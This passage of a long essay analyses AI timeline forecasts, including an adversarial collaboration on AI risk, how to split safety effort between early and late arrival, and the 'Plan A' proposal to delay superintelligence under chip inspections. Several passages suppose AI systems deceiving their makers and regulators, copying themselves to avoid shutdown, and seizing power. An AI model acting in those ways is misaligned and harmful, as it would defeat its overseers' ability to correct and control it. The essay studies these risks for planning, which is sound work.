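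The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued with one another online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", which were questions, usually resolvable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

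| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI causes any of a wider set of severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups agreed that it would probably arrive this century, but the median sceptic expected at least another 350 years to pass before AI had as much power over people as people have over other species.

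The ratio between the groups' estimates of harm is about 170 to 1 for the period to 2100, but only 4 to 3 over a thousand years. The thousand-year question also covers more outcomes, including a halving of the human population and a severe fall in well-being, so some of the agreement may come from these added outcomes rather than the longer period.

A rough calculation shows that both changes could matter. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is 19 times their 0.12% estimate for an existential catastrophe. They must therefore have thought that the milder harms were much more likely, that the risk would rise after 2100, or both. Their answers may also have been slightly inconsistent, since few people have practice forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000.

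The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger. Some added that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. These reasons don't obviously explain a delay of three and a half centuries, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the gap between powerful AI and AI's displacement of humans among the questions that need more research.

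The study shows that sceptics expected the worst harms to come late, if at all. It provides only indirect evidence that they expected benefits early, because its main questions didn't cover benefits. It also used a tiny sample of people chosen for their strong disagreement, so the medians don't represent forecasters or AI experts in general.

Weeks of argument barely changed anyone's mind. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

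#### Which outcome needs more things to go right

The concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". The sceptics left this claim out when they described the same position. A reader of the institute's summary noticed this difference, which may explain much of the gap.

Suppose five safeguards protect against a catastrophe, and each has an independent 20% chance of failing. If the catastrophe requires all five to fail, its chance is 0.03%. If a single failure is enough, its chance is 67%. Two people can therefore agree on each safeguard's chance of failing and still give estimates of the catastrophe's chance that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

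The sceptics' picture fits better when people can notice an attack and stop it at several points, while the concerned picture fits better when a system's makers have to get its aims, security and supervision all right. Safeguards also don't fail independently. An AI that can deceive its makers can probably deceive the regulator too, which makes five safeguards much weaker than they look.

### What can lie behind two different dates

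A forecaster who gives dangers an earlier date than benefits may actually expect the dangers sooner, for reasons such as those above. But the dates can also differ because the forecaster is quoting different percentiles, or because much more is at stake on one side.

#### Different percentiles

Ord's forecast for transformative AI shows how much the choice of percentile can change a date. The milestone requires both the ability to take over the world and a doubling of the rate of progress, so the danger and the benefit arrive together. The 10th percentile was about early 2029 and the median was 2038. Someone who quoted the 10th percentile for the danger and the median for the benefit would put them about nine years apart, although the forecast gives them the same date.

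Using the two percentiles for different plans is often sensible. A safety team that prepares only for 2038 has a 50% chance of being late, which could be disastrous. If a health service cancels its hospital building because it hopes for miracle cures by 2029, it has a 90% chance of regretting the decision. Mowshowitz accordingly thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future in 2027, but rejects any plan that assumes more time than that.

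The choice of percentile should depend on which mistake would do more harm, and this doesn't always mean using an early date for dangers and a late date for benefits. If AI cured most cancers in the early 2030s, pension funds would have to pay many people for much longer than expected. A cautious fund should therefore plan for such a benefit to arrive early.

Medians cause a further problem, because a catastrophe may never happen. Anyone who thinks AI will probably never cause one has, in effect, a median date of "never", so their median date for benefits must come first, even if they think the danger is greatest in the next two years. Comparing the chance of each outcome by the same year is clearer than comparing two dates.

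Christiano's and Amodei's forecasts differ in this way. Christiano's 10% chance of takeover within a year describes an early tail, and it is compatible with takeover never happening. Amodei's five to ten years is a central guess that assumes powerful AI has already arrived and that things go well. Comparing "within a year" with "five to ten years" therefore does not show that the experts expect takeover before cures.

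#### Different stakes

People also talk more about the outcome that matters more, and listeners can easily mistake this for a claim about timing. If a pandemic had a 2% chance of killing 80 million people within three years, and a new medicine had a 50% chance of saving 300,000 in the same period, the expected loss would be 1.6 million lives and the expected gain 150,000. A government could reasonably devote ten times as much effort to the pandemic while believing the medicine was 25 times as likely.

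One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration told Rosenberg and colleagues, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Sceptics like these may support urgent precautions without expecting the danger to come soon, or at all.

Asking a forecaster for the chance of each outcome by 2030 and by 2040 would remove the effects of percentiles and stakes. If the forecaster still gives the danger a higher chance than the benefit by 2030, they do expect it sooner.

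### Checking the same reasons on both sides

Factors that slow or speed up the development of cures may have the same effect on dangers such as a takeover. Forecasters can test their views by checking how each bottleneck or source of acceleration they apply to one outcome would affect the other.

| Reason | Effect on cures | Effect on a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and official approval take years | Delays them | Little, because an AI seizing power wouldn't seek approval |
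| Laboratory experiments take time | Delays them | Delays it if the AI needs new weapons, but not if existing machines are enough |
| Hospitals, firms and governments adopt AI slowly | Delays them | Delays it by leaving fewer systems under AI's control |
| AI makes mistakes that are hard to spot | Delays them until people can check the work | Delays it, perhaps for longer, because one mistake could expose the attempt |
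| AI speeds up science | Brings them closer | Brings it closer, unless defences improve even faster |

Only the first row clearly supports dating dangers earlier than benefits. The others mostly move both dates in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Someone who thinks AI will take decades to change the world because institutions adopt technology slowly should therefore hesitate to predict a takeover in 2027, unless the takeover could bypass those institutions. Dismissing the risk is also hard to square with expecting AI to cure most diseases by 2035, because the same AI could presumably do much else.

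In the Planned Obsolescence essay discussed earlier, Cotra traces a wide range of disagreements to how fast physical technology will progress once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. If progress is fast enough, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain a lead of centuries in weapons, and a misaligned AI could invent the means to wipe people out and survive without them. If AI raises progress only slightly above today's pace, neither is likely. Cotra doesn't apply this to medicine, but the same speed should affect how quickly new treatments appear. A forecaster who assumes fast progress in weapons but slow progress in drug discovery needs to explain the difference.

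#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's essays are a good test case because they cover both the dangers and the benefits at length. In 2024 he argued that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would run into physical limits when it built hardware or experimented on living things. In 2026 he wrote that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. An obvious objection is that the physical limits should slow the takeover too.

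Amodei partly answers this by pointing out that the AI could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new ones. It might not need robots at all, since people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. This is a good reason to think a takeover might skip some of the steps that slow down biology, but a weaker reason to think it would be quick, because organising people and building robots also take time. Amodei gives no date for a takeover and rejects the view that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles, so his essays don't contradict each other here.

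The essays differ more in how much weight they give to AI that improves AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected this effect to be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit progress. In 2026 he wrote that this feedback loop had already started and that AI was perhaps only one or two years from building its successor alone. He may have seen new evidence, but if the loop is stronger than he thought in 2024, the medical forecast should change too, at least for discoveries that depend more on ingenuity than on slow experiments.

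The sceptics' reasons need the same check. If a long tail of tasks will need people for centuries, as some of the sceptics argued, it should delay the benefits too. A hospital can't run without staff until its last few essential jobs are automated. Sceptics can reply that most benefits don't require full automation, while displacing humanity does. That is fair, but it is a much better reason to expect useful assistants soon than to expect an early end to disease.

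### A new medicine and an engineered pathogen

A new medicine and an engineered pathogen make a good final test because both depend on progress in biology. Even if AI makes biological design much faster, both still need laboratory work, which takes time and can fail. After that, they face very different obstacles.

The medicine has to help most patients without seriously harming many of them. Its makers must show this in trials, win approval, manufacture it to a high standard and persuade someone to pay for it. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth having. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well would need about a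 ninth as many.

Better drugs could pass through trials much faster, even under present rules. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Some trials will be harder to shorten. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, researchers may have to watch people age, unless they find an early measure that reliably predicts the result.

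An attacker doesn't need approval, payment or evidence of safety, and a contagious agent spreads without anyone's help. But an attacker has to want to kill large numbers of people, acquire the ability, work in secret and keep going for months. Amodei argues that the same person has rarely had both the ability and the motive, because someone with the training to cause a pandemic usually has a career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive. He takes most seriously the objection that few of these people would use it, since many lack patience and an infection could easily kill the attacker. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of people.

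This example uses invented numbers to show how this affects the dates. Suppose 50 million people have access to a sufficiently capable AI, and each has a one in a billion chance per year of carrying out a successful attack. The chance of a successful attack is then about 5% a year. Suppose also that an important new medicine has a 10% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance within seven.

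| | Medicine | Attack | Attack, if safeguards stop 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | Year 4 | Year 2 | Year 21 |
| 50% chance by | Year 7 | Year 14 | Year 139 |

Without safeguards, the danger comes first at the 10th percentile and the medicine comes first at the median. A biosecurity official and a drug company could therefore correctly report opposite orders from the same forecast. With safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, the medicine comes first at both percentiles. The order depends heavily on what people do, including whether AI companies block dangerous requests and whether governments make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Amodei supports both measures.

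The consistency test also applies to defence. If AI speeds up biology enough to make an attack easier, it should also help scientists design vaccines, tests and treatments. But a vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people while the pathogen spreads. Amodei therefore expects the attacker to have the advantage unless the response is extremely fast. Quicker trials for treatments that clearly work would bring cures sooner and shorten the wait for a vaccine after an attack.

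## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

Someone who thinks AI could transform the world in two years or in twenty has to decide how much time and money to spend preparing for each case. They should divide their effort in proportion to each timeline's probability multiplied by its leverage, not by probability alone. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if that timeline turns out to be right.

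Suppose a funder has 12 equal grants to make and considers late arrival three times as likely as early arrival. The first grant aimed at early arrival would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points if AI did arrive early. The first grant aimed at late arrival would cut it by 0.1 points if AI arrived late. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
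| Probability | 25% | 75% |
| Leverage of the first grant | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Probability × leverage | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Grants, by probability alone | 3 | 9 |
| Grants, by probability × leverage | 8 | 4 |

If every grant did as much good as the first, the funder should spend everything on early arrival. In practice, a funder picks the best projects first, so later grants do less good. If the second grant for each case does half as much good as the first, the third does a third as much, and so on, the funder should divide the money so that the last grant for each case does the same amount of good. This happens with eight grants for early arrival and four for late arrival, because 0.15 ÷ 8 = 0.075 ÷ 4. Early arrival then gets two-thirds of the money even though it is less likely. This split cuts the overall risk by about 0.56 points, compared with 0.49 points for the split by probability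 alone.

### Reasons to favour early arrival

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) made an early formal case that AI safety researchers were neglecting early arrival. It compares work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes "later", in the 50 years after that. Most of the dates people now debate fall within the "soon" period.

One reason to favour preparing for early arrival is that people have a better idea of what will help. Another is that early arrival leaves less time for others to contribute, and extra work on a problem does more when fewer others will work on it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will do before they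 need the solution. If early arrival left time for 1,000 researcher-years of work and late arrival for 10,000, an extra researcher-year would add ten times as much to the chance of success if arrival were early.

The value of work for "soon", divided by the value of work for "later", is therefore the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of them from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were:

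- 0.22 for the probability of "soon" relative to "later"
- 1.5 for how relevant today's work would be in each case
- 10 for the total work on "later" relative to "soon"

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work for early arrival was worth about three times as much as work for late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that each field grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today keeps it 1% larger forever. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the deadline. The median estimate was that "later" had received three times as much work as "soon", so on this model work for early arrival was worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work for late arrival.

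Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models, and the inputs are very uncertain. The five estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to 10. The safest conclusion is that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity aimed at one date is often better than an ordinary one aimed at the other.

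People also favour working on early arrival because they expect it to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. If the risk of an AI takeover were 40% with early arrival and 10% with late arrival, a safety technique that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce it by four percentage points in the first case and one in the second. But the same technique may not remove the same fraction in both cases. If an early takeover could happen in many ways, blocking one of them might lower the risk very little.

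Leverage can greatly change priorities, even for someone who expects the important years to come fairly late. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* gives Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of "decision importance", meaning how much of what matters will be decided in each period. The last two columns below add invented figures for leverage.

| Period | Decision importance | Assumed leverage | Resulting share of effort |
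|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 4 | 33% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 2 | 28% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1.5 | 17% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1 | 22% |

The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest. But these multipliers depend partly on few people working on early arrival, which may no longer be true among AI safety specialists. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord writes that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists already prepare heavily for it and may even be betting on it, though he admits he can't see everyone's plans. If he is right, an extra safety researcher planning for 2027 adds less than an extra civil servant doing the same.

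### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that the usual case for focusing on early arrival leaves out how good the future would be if people prevented a takeover. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies almost certainly reaches superintelligence first, takeoff is fast, and governments are about as unprepared as they were when the note appeared in January. By 2035, the world has had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as the models of early 2026, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the United States and China are equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower still, and safety researchers have had almost two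 more decades to learn and raise money.

MacAskill and Taylor divide useful work into two kinds. The first reduces the chance of an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The second makes that future better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

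Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 0.2 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then worth 0.002. If that future is worth 0.3, the same cut is worth 0.003, so cutting the risk by a given amount is worth more in the scenario where the future without a takeover would be better.

#### The value of a future without a takeover

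MacAskill and Taylor each estimated this value by multiplying civilisation's chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. Each chance is conditional on avoiding the failures in the rows above it.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
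| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People think well about their values and can trade with those who disagree | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's values are several times higher than MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates affect where to direct effort. Both put 2035 first. It came out 30–50% more valuable than 2027 and 55–90% more valuable than 2045. (Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce the top of the second range from about 90% to about 75%. The order of the three dates stays the same.)

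The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because China is more likely to lead. Both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at around 50% if China leads, a political judgement that readers may well dispute. If a Chinese lead were no more dangerous than an American one, the first row would change to about 79%, 92% and 94% using Taylor's own inputs, and the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would keep rising with later dates.

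#### Which date suits which work

The estimates give researchers a rough test. If the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. If they think 2027 is half as likely as 2035, they need a cut of at least 2.6 to 3 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once pass the test, before adjusting for probability. They already know the subject and the people, and their help will be scarcer if AI arrives early. Funders probably don't pass it, because even tens of billions of dollars can't quickly produce trained researchers and working organisations. With more time, funders could also pay for AI to do safety research, if takeoff is slow enough to leave a period when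 AI can do this work and is still under control.

If superintelligence arrives later, resources also have more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. At that pace, it would be two to six times larger at the end of 2035 than at the end of 2027. But governments and other funders would probably have become involved by then too, leaving fewer neglected problems to spend the extra money on.

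For work that improves a future without a takeover, the note tentatively favours dates around 2045. Society is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then, so an improvement is more likely to matter. It is unclear whether people can improve the future more if AI arrives late. They would know more but probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI, especially if a government or a Chinese company does.

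MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in these numbers. They call their piece a rough research note and several of their inputs "illegible guesses". Before making the estimates, they thought later dates would probably lead to better futures. Afterwards, they wrote that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They see their main contribution as the reminder that preventing takeover is worth more in some futures than in others. That point holds whatever the true percentages are, but their estimates are too uncertain to justify moving someone out of a job they do unusually well.

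Readers of the note must also supply their own probabilities for the three scenarios, and the evidence of November 2026 directly affects those probabilities. A researcher who agrees with the AI Futures Project that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 should give much more weight to the earliest scenario than one who agrees with Erdil. But the end of 2027 is only about 13 months away, so work aimed at that scenario has much leverage only if it can produce results within months.

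### How fast to spend

Funders also have to decide how much to keep for later. Money left in the bank earns interest, but it may be useless once AI has transformed the world.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool for calculating the best spending schedule. The paper tentatively concludes that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, they were spending at most 3%. Ignoring interest, a fund that spent 5% a year would still have 77% of its money after five years, while one that spent 35% would have 12%.

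*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, whose recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressively early date for AGI. Asking whether early dates call for faster spending, it answers "Yes. Maybe." and adds that the model is certainly wrong. The two models' recommended rates overlap only at 5%, so the models are more useful as a case against spending almost nothing than as a guide to the right rate.

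### Projects that take years

Ord judges a slow project by the chance that transformative AI will arrive before the project has its effect. He applies this test to writing another book, which he had thought there was no time to do after *The Precipice* came out. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to absorb it. On his broad forecast, transformative AI has only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were not a concern, so it would need to be only 1.25 times as good as an alternative with an immediate effect to be worth choosing.

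The result is quite different for someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. The table assumes a constant hazard rate over the next 13 months, then a 10% chance of arrival in each later year if AI hasn't already arrived.

| Time until the project pays off | Chance that it pays off before AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 85% |
| 1 year | 53% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 20% |

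This reader should expect a five-year book to lose two-thirds of its value. To be worth choosing, it would have to be 2.6 times as good as a three-month project, but only 1.6 times as good as a one-year project, because AI may well arrive before the one-year project produces its benefits too. People who expect AI very soon sometimes abandon a five-year plan for a one-year plan that is half as good, which would be a mistake even on these odds.

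The test is too simple because it treats a project as worthless if it is late and fully valuable if it is on time. A book that comes out a month before AI transforms the world has hardly any time to change minds, while a research field can start to help within a year or two of its founding. Ord also points out that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now, while fewer people do it. If that doubled the value of the faster alternative, his book would have to be 2.5 times as good instead of 1.25 times.

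Even so, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they take AI into account. He gives examples of slow projects that became valuable. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. When Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But most new organisations and fields don't grow like this, so a person planning a slow project should judge it by its average result, including the likely failures.

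Plans for late arrival also have to survive changes nobody can predict. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and by 2035 a burst bubble may have wiped out some of today's leading companies. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to rely less on the details of the present, including who is in charge.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong date

If 2027 passes quietly, people who warned about it may lose the public's trust while they still need it to help prepare for AI's later arrival. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that if AI is given a 1% chance of arriving early and doesn't, people will look back and think the chance was always close to zero, and the embarrassment could make it harder to win attention for the more likely late case.

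Press coverage of *AI 2027* suggests how this could happen. When its forecasters published later dates, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the original prediction now seemed "too optimistic" and that superintelligence might come closer to 2034. The article did mention that the forecasters had never treated 2027 as a certainty. During 2026, they moved their dates earlier. Readers who had relaxed after the first correction may have found the second hard to take seriously.

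Careful wording can reduce the trust lost when a warning proves wrong. In an invented example, a campaigner thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will arrive in 2027. Saying flatly that it will arrive that year gains 10 points if it does and loses 6 points of trust if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 0.4. Saying that there is a serious chance of 2027 but that a later date is more likely is less striking, so it gains only 8 points if AI arrives that year, but it loses only 1 if AI doesn't. The second statement has an expected gain of 2.6, and it is also more honest because it matches what the campaigner believes.

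The opposite mistake is to be unprepared when AI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues list the possible results, including dangerous abilities released without safeguards and regulators who don't know what to do. Everyone would notice such failures, but the harm from preparing too early is harder to see. A badly designed rule might favour large companies that can afford to comply, or discourage research that would have helped defenders, and there is no way to count the inventions people didn't pursue because of it.

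People who favour early preparation often argue that it is better to be ten years early than one day late. That argument is right for cheap measures, such as training officials to test AI models, because those officials would be useful in any case. It is much less convincing for expensive ones. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any spending if people never ask what else they could spend the money on.

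### A PhD, an institution, an emergency plan and a law

Some choices work reasonably well whenever AI arrives, while others depend heavily on the date.

| Choice | AI arrives by 2028 | AI arrives around 2035 | AI arrives around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-year PhD begun in 2027 | Almost no use as preparation | Leaves about three years to use it | Leaves time for a career and for training others |
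| A new institution that tests AI | Useful only if it can start within months | Useful | Useful if it keeps up with the technology |
| An emergency plan | Very useful | Useful if someone keeps it up to date | Needs rewriting, but cost little |
| A law tied to what AI can do | Useful if passed in time | Useful | Useful, with amendments |
| A law tied to today's companies and methods | Useful if passed in time | Probably out of date | Almost certainly out of date |

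Of these, the PhD depends most on the arrival date. Multiplier discusses the similar case of a master's degree, which gives up a year or two of work now for greater skill later. On Greenblatt's figures, only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, which favours the degree, but greater leverage in the early years can reverse that. Both a degree and research aimed at a late date lose value if more people work on AI safety later. The degree is more flexible, though, because the research depends on a guess about what AI will look like by then, and a graduate can adapt.

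An institution that can test AI systems is useful under almost any forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build such expertise whenever they expect AI to arrive, but concede that some of it may not mature in time if AI arrives within a few years. A government that fears early arrival should therefore expand an existing team before it founds a new agency. Other institutions mostly help if AI arrives later. MacAskill and Taylor's example is an AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to build and matter most if China took the lead.

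Officials can write emergency plans quickly and at little expense. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military plans for a crisis over Taiwan, which governments prepare without first agreeing on how likely the crisis is. A plan for AI might set out who can order a company to shut down a model, and how officials would reach the company's engineers at night.

Sarma and colleagues suggest basing each law on the evidence relevant to it. Security rules should depend on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI actually affects jobs, but legislators need to build the systems that deliver it in advance, because they take years to set up. A law that slowed AI development would change when AI advances arrive, which raises separate questions about what would be lost by waiting.

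Sarma and colleagues also propose signs that should make governments reconsider a late arrival date, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks alone. At the recent pace measured by METR, the time horizon of public models would reach two working weeks around May 2027, so an annual review could easily be too slow. But they warn against tying an automatic response to any such sign, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing dramatic changes in policy. A sensible compromise is for each sign to trigger a review by a named official within a fixed time, without committing the government to a particular response.

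#### Whether the date matters much at all

Some people think attention to dates adds little. Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most of the necessary actions are the same whenever AGI comes, such as improving companies' risk assessments, staffing governments with competent people, and beginning serious regulation. He added that between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images, but this didn't help them prepare very much because people still had to examine each system once it existed to work out its particular risks.

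Brundage made an exception for extreme differences, such as AGI in one year instead of a hundred. Few people took a one-year forecast seriously in 2022, but several well-informed forecasters now do, so his exception applies to part of the current debate. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That seems right for a government deciding whether to write an emergency plan, since it should write one either way, but it is wrong for a student deciding whether to spend 2027 to 2030 in graduate school or working at a company building AI.

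## What waiting would cost and gain

Governments and companies can influence when superintelligence arrives, so a far date can be a choice as well as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed proposal for choosing a far date. Its scenario is a recommendation, unlike the forecast in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

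### Plan A

The authors call their proposal Plan A. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains its four principles:

- Buy time by banning runaway improvement of AI by AI.
- Make AI research public, including how companies train their models, but keep customers' conversations private.
- Let other companies and countries catch up.
- Make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the chips the other has added since it began.

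The plan relies on inspections, so neither government has to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. Only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

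During the ten-year delay, companies keep building stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and stop in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment (making an AI's aims match people's) inside data centres they can't escape, while human inspectors and AIs from other companies watch them. AIs also do most other work. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years.

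For Plan A to work, the United States and China have to sign the deal and keep it for about a decade. Inspectors have to catch cheating, and any secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips has to take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, as the authors calculate it would. The expert-level AIs have to stay under control even if their aims are slightly wrong, and alignment has to be solvable with their help. The authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

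Alexander explains why the proposal doesn't call for a fifty-year wait. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project would get closer to success every year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't track every computer that powerful. Meanwhile the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

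### The break-even for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the current death toll at 170,000 people a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive (1 − 0.9925^10).

Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now, and *q* the chance if they build it in ten years. The expected fraction of today's people left alive is 1 − *p* if companies build it now and 0.928 × (1 − *q*) if they wait. Waiting therefore saves lives if it cuts the risk by more than 0.072 × (1 − *q*). This threshold is about 7 percentage points when *q* is small, and falls to about 6 when *q* is 15%, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe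 anyway.

Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. A wait that cut a 50% risk to 15% would pass this test, saving nearly six times as many people as would be lost by waiting. It would still pass easily if losing control killed only half of humanity. But for someone who puts the present risk at 5%, no ten-year wait can pass, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would be lost by waiting. A two-year wait might pass, because only 1.5% would be lost.

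The cost of waiting depends on what else happens during the decade and afterwards. These examples use invented numbers.

| Assumption | Share of people a ten-year wait costs |
|---|---|
| Deaths continue at today's rate until superintelligence arrives, then almost stop | 7.2% |
| Weaker AI halves the death rate after five years | 5.5% |
| The benefits take ten years to reach people if superintelligence comes now, but three if it comes later | 2.2% |
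| Each year of waiting adds a 0.2% chance that war or a pandemic kills everyone | 9.1% |

Waiting for superintelligence postpones its benefits even if they would be slow to reach people. If cures take ten years to reach patients whenever superintelligence arrives, a ten-year wait still postpones them by ten years. The postponement is shorter only if people use the wait to reduce the later delay, for instance by speeding up clinical trials.

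A wait can also fail halfway. Suppose the risk is 30% now and would be 10% after a completed wait, but 35% if the deal collapsed after five years and companies raced ahead with more chips. Building superintelligence now would leave an expected 70% of people alive, compared with 83% after a completed wait and 63% after a failed one. Waiting is then better if the chance of collapse is below about 65%.

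The comparison above counts lives rather than years of life. If superintelligence could make old people young again, an 85-year-old who died during the wait would lose as many years as a child. If it could only cure some diseases, most of those who died waiting would lose a few years each, while the average person would lose decades in a catastrophe. In that case, waiting could be justified even if it cut the risk by well under 7 percentage points.

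### Counting future generations

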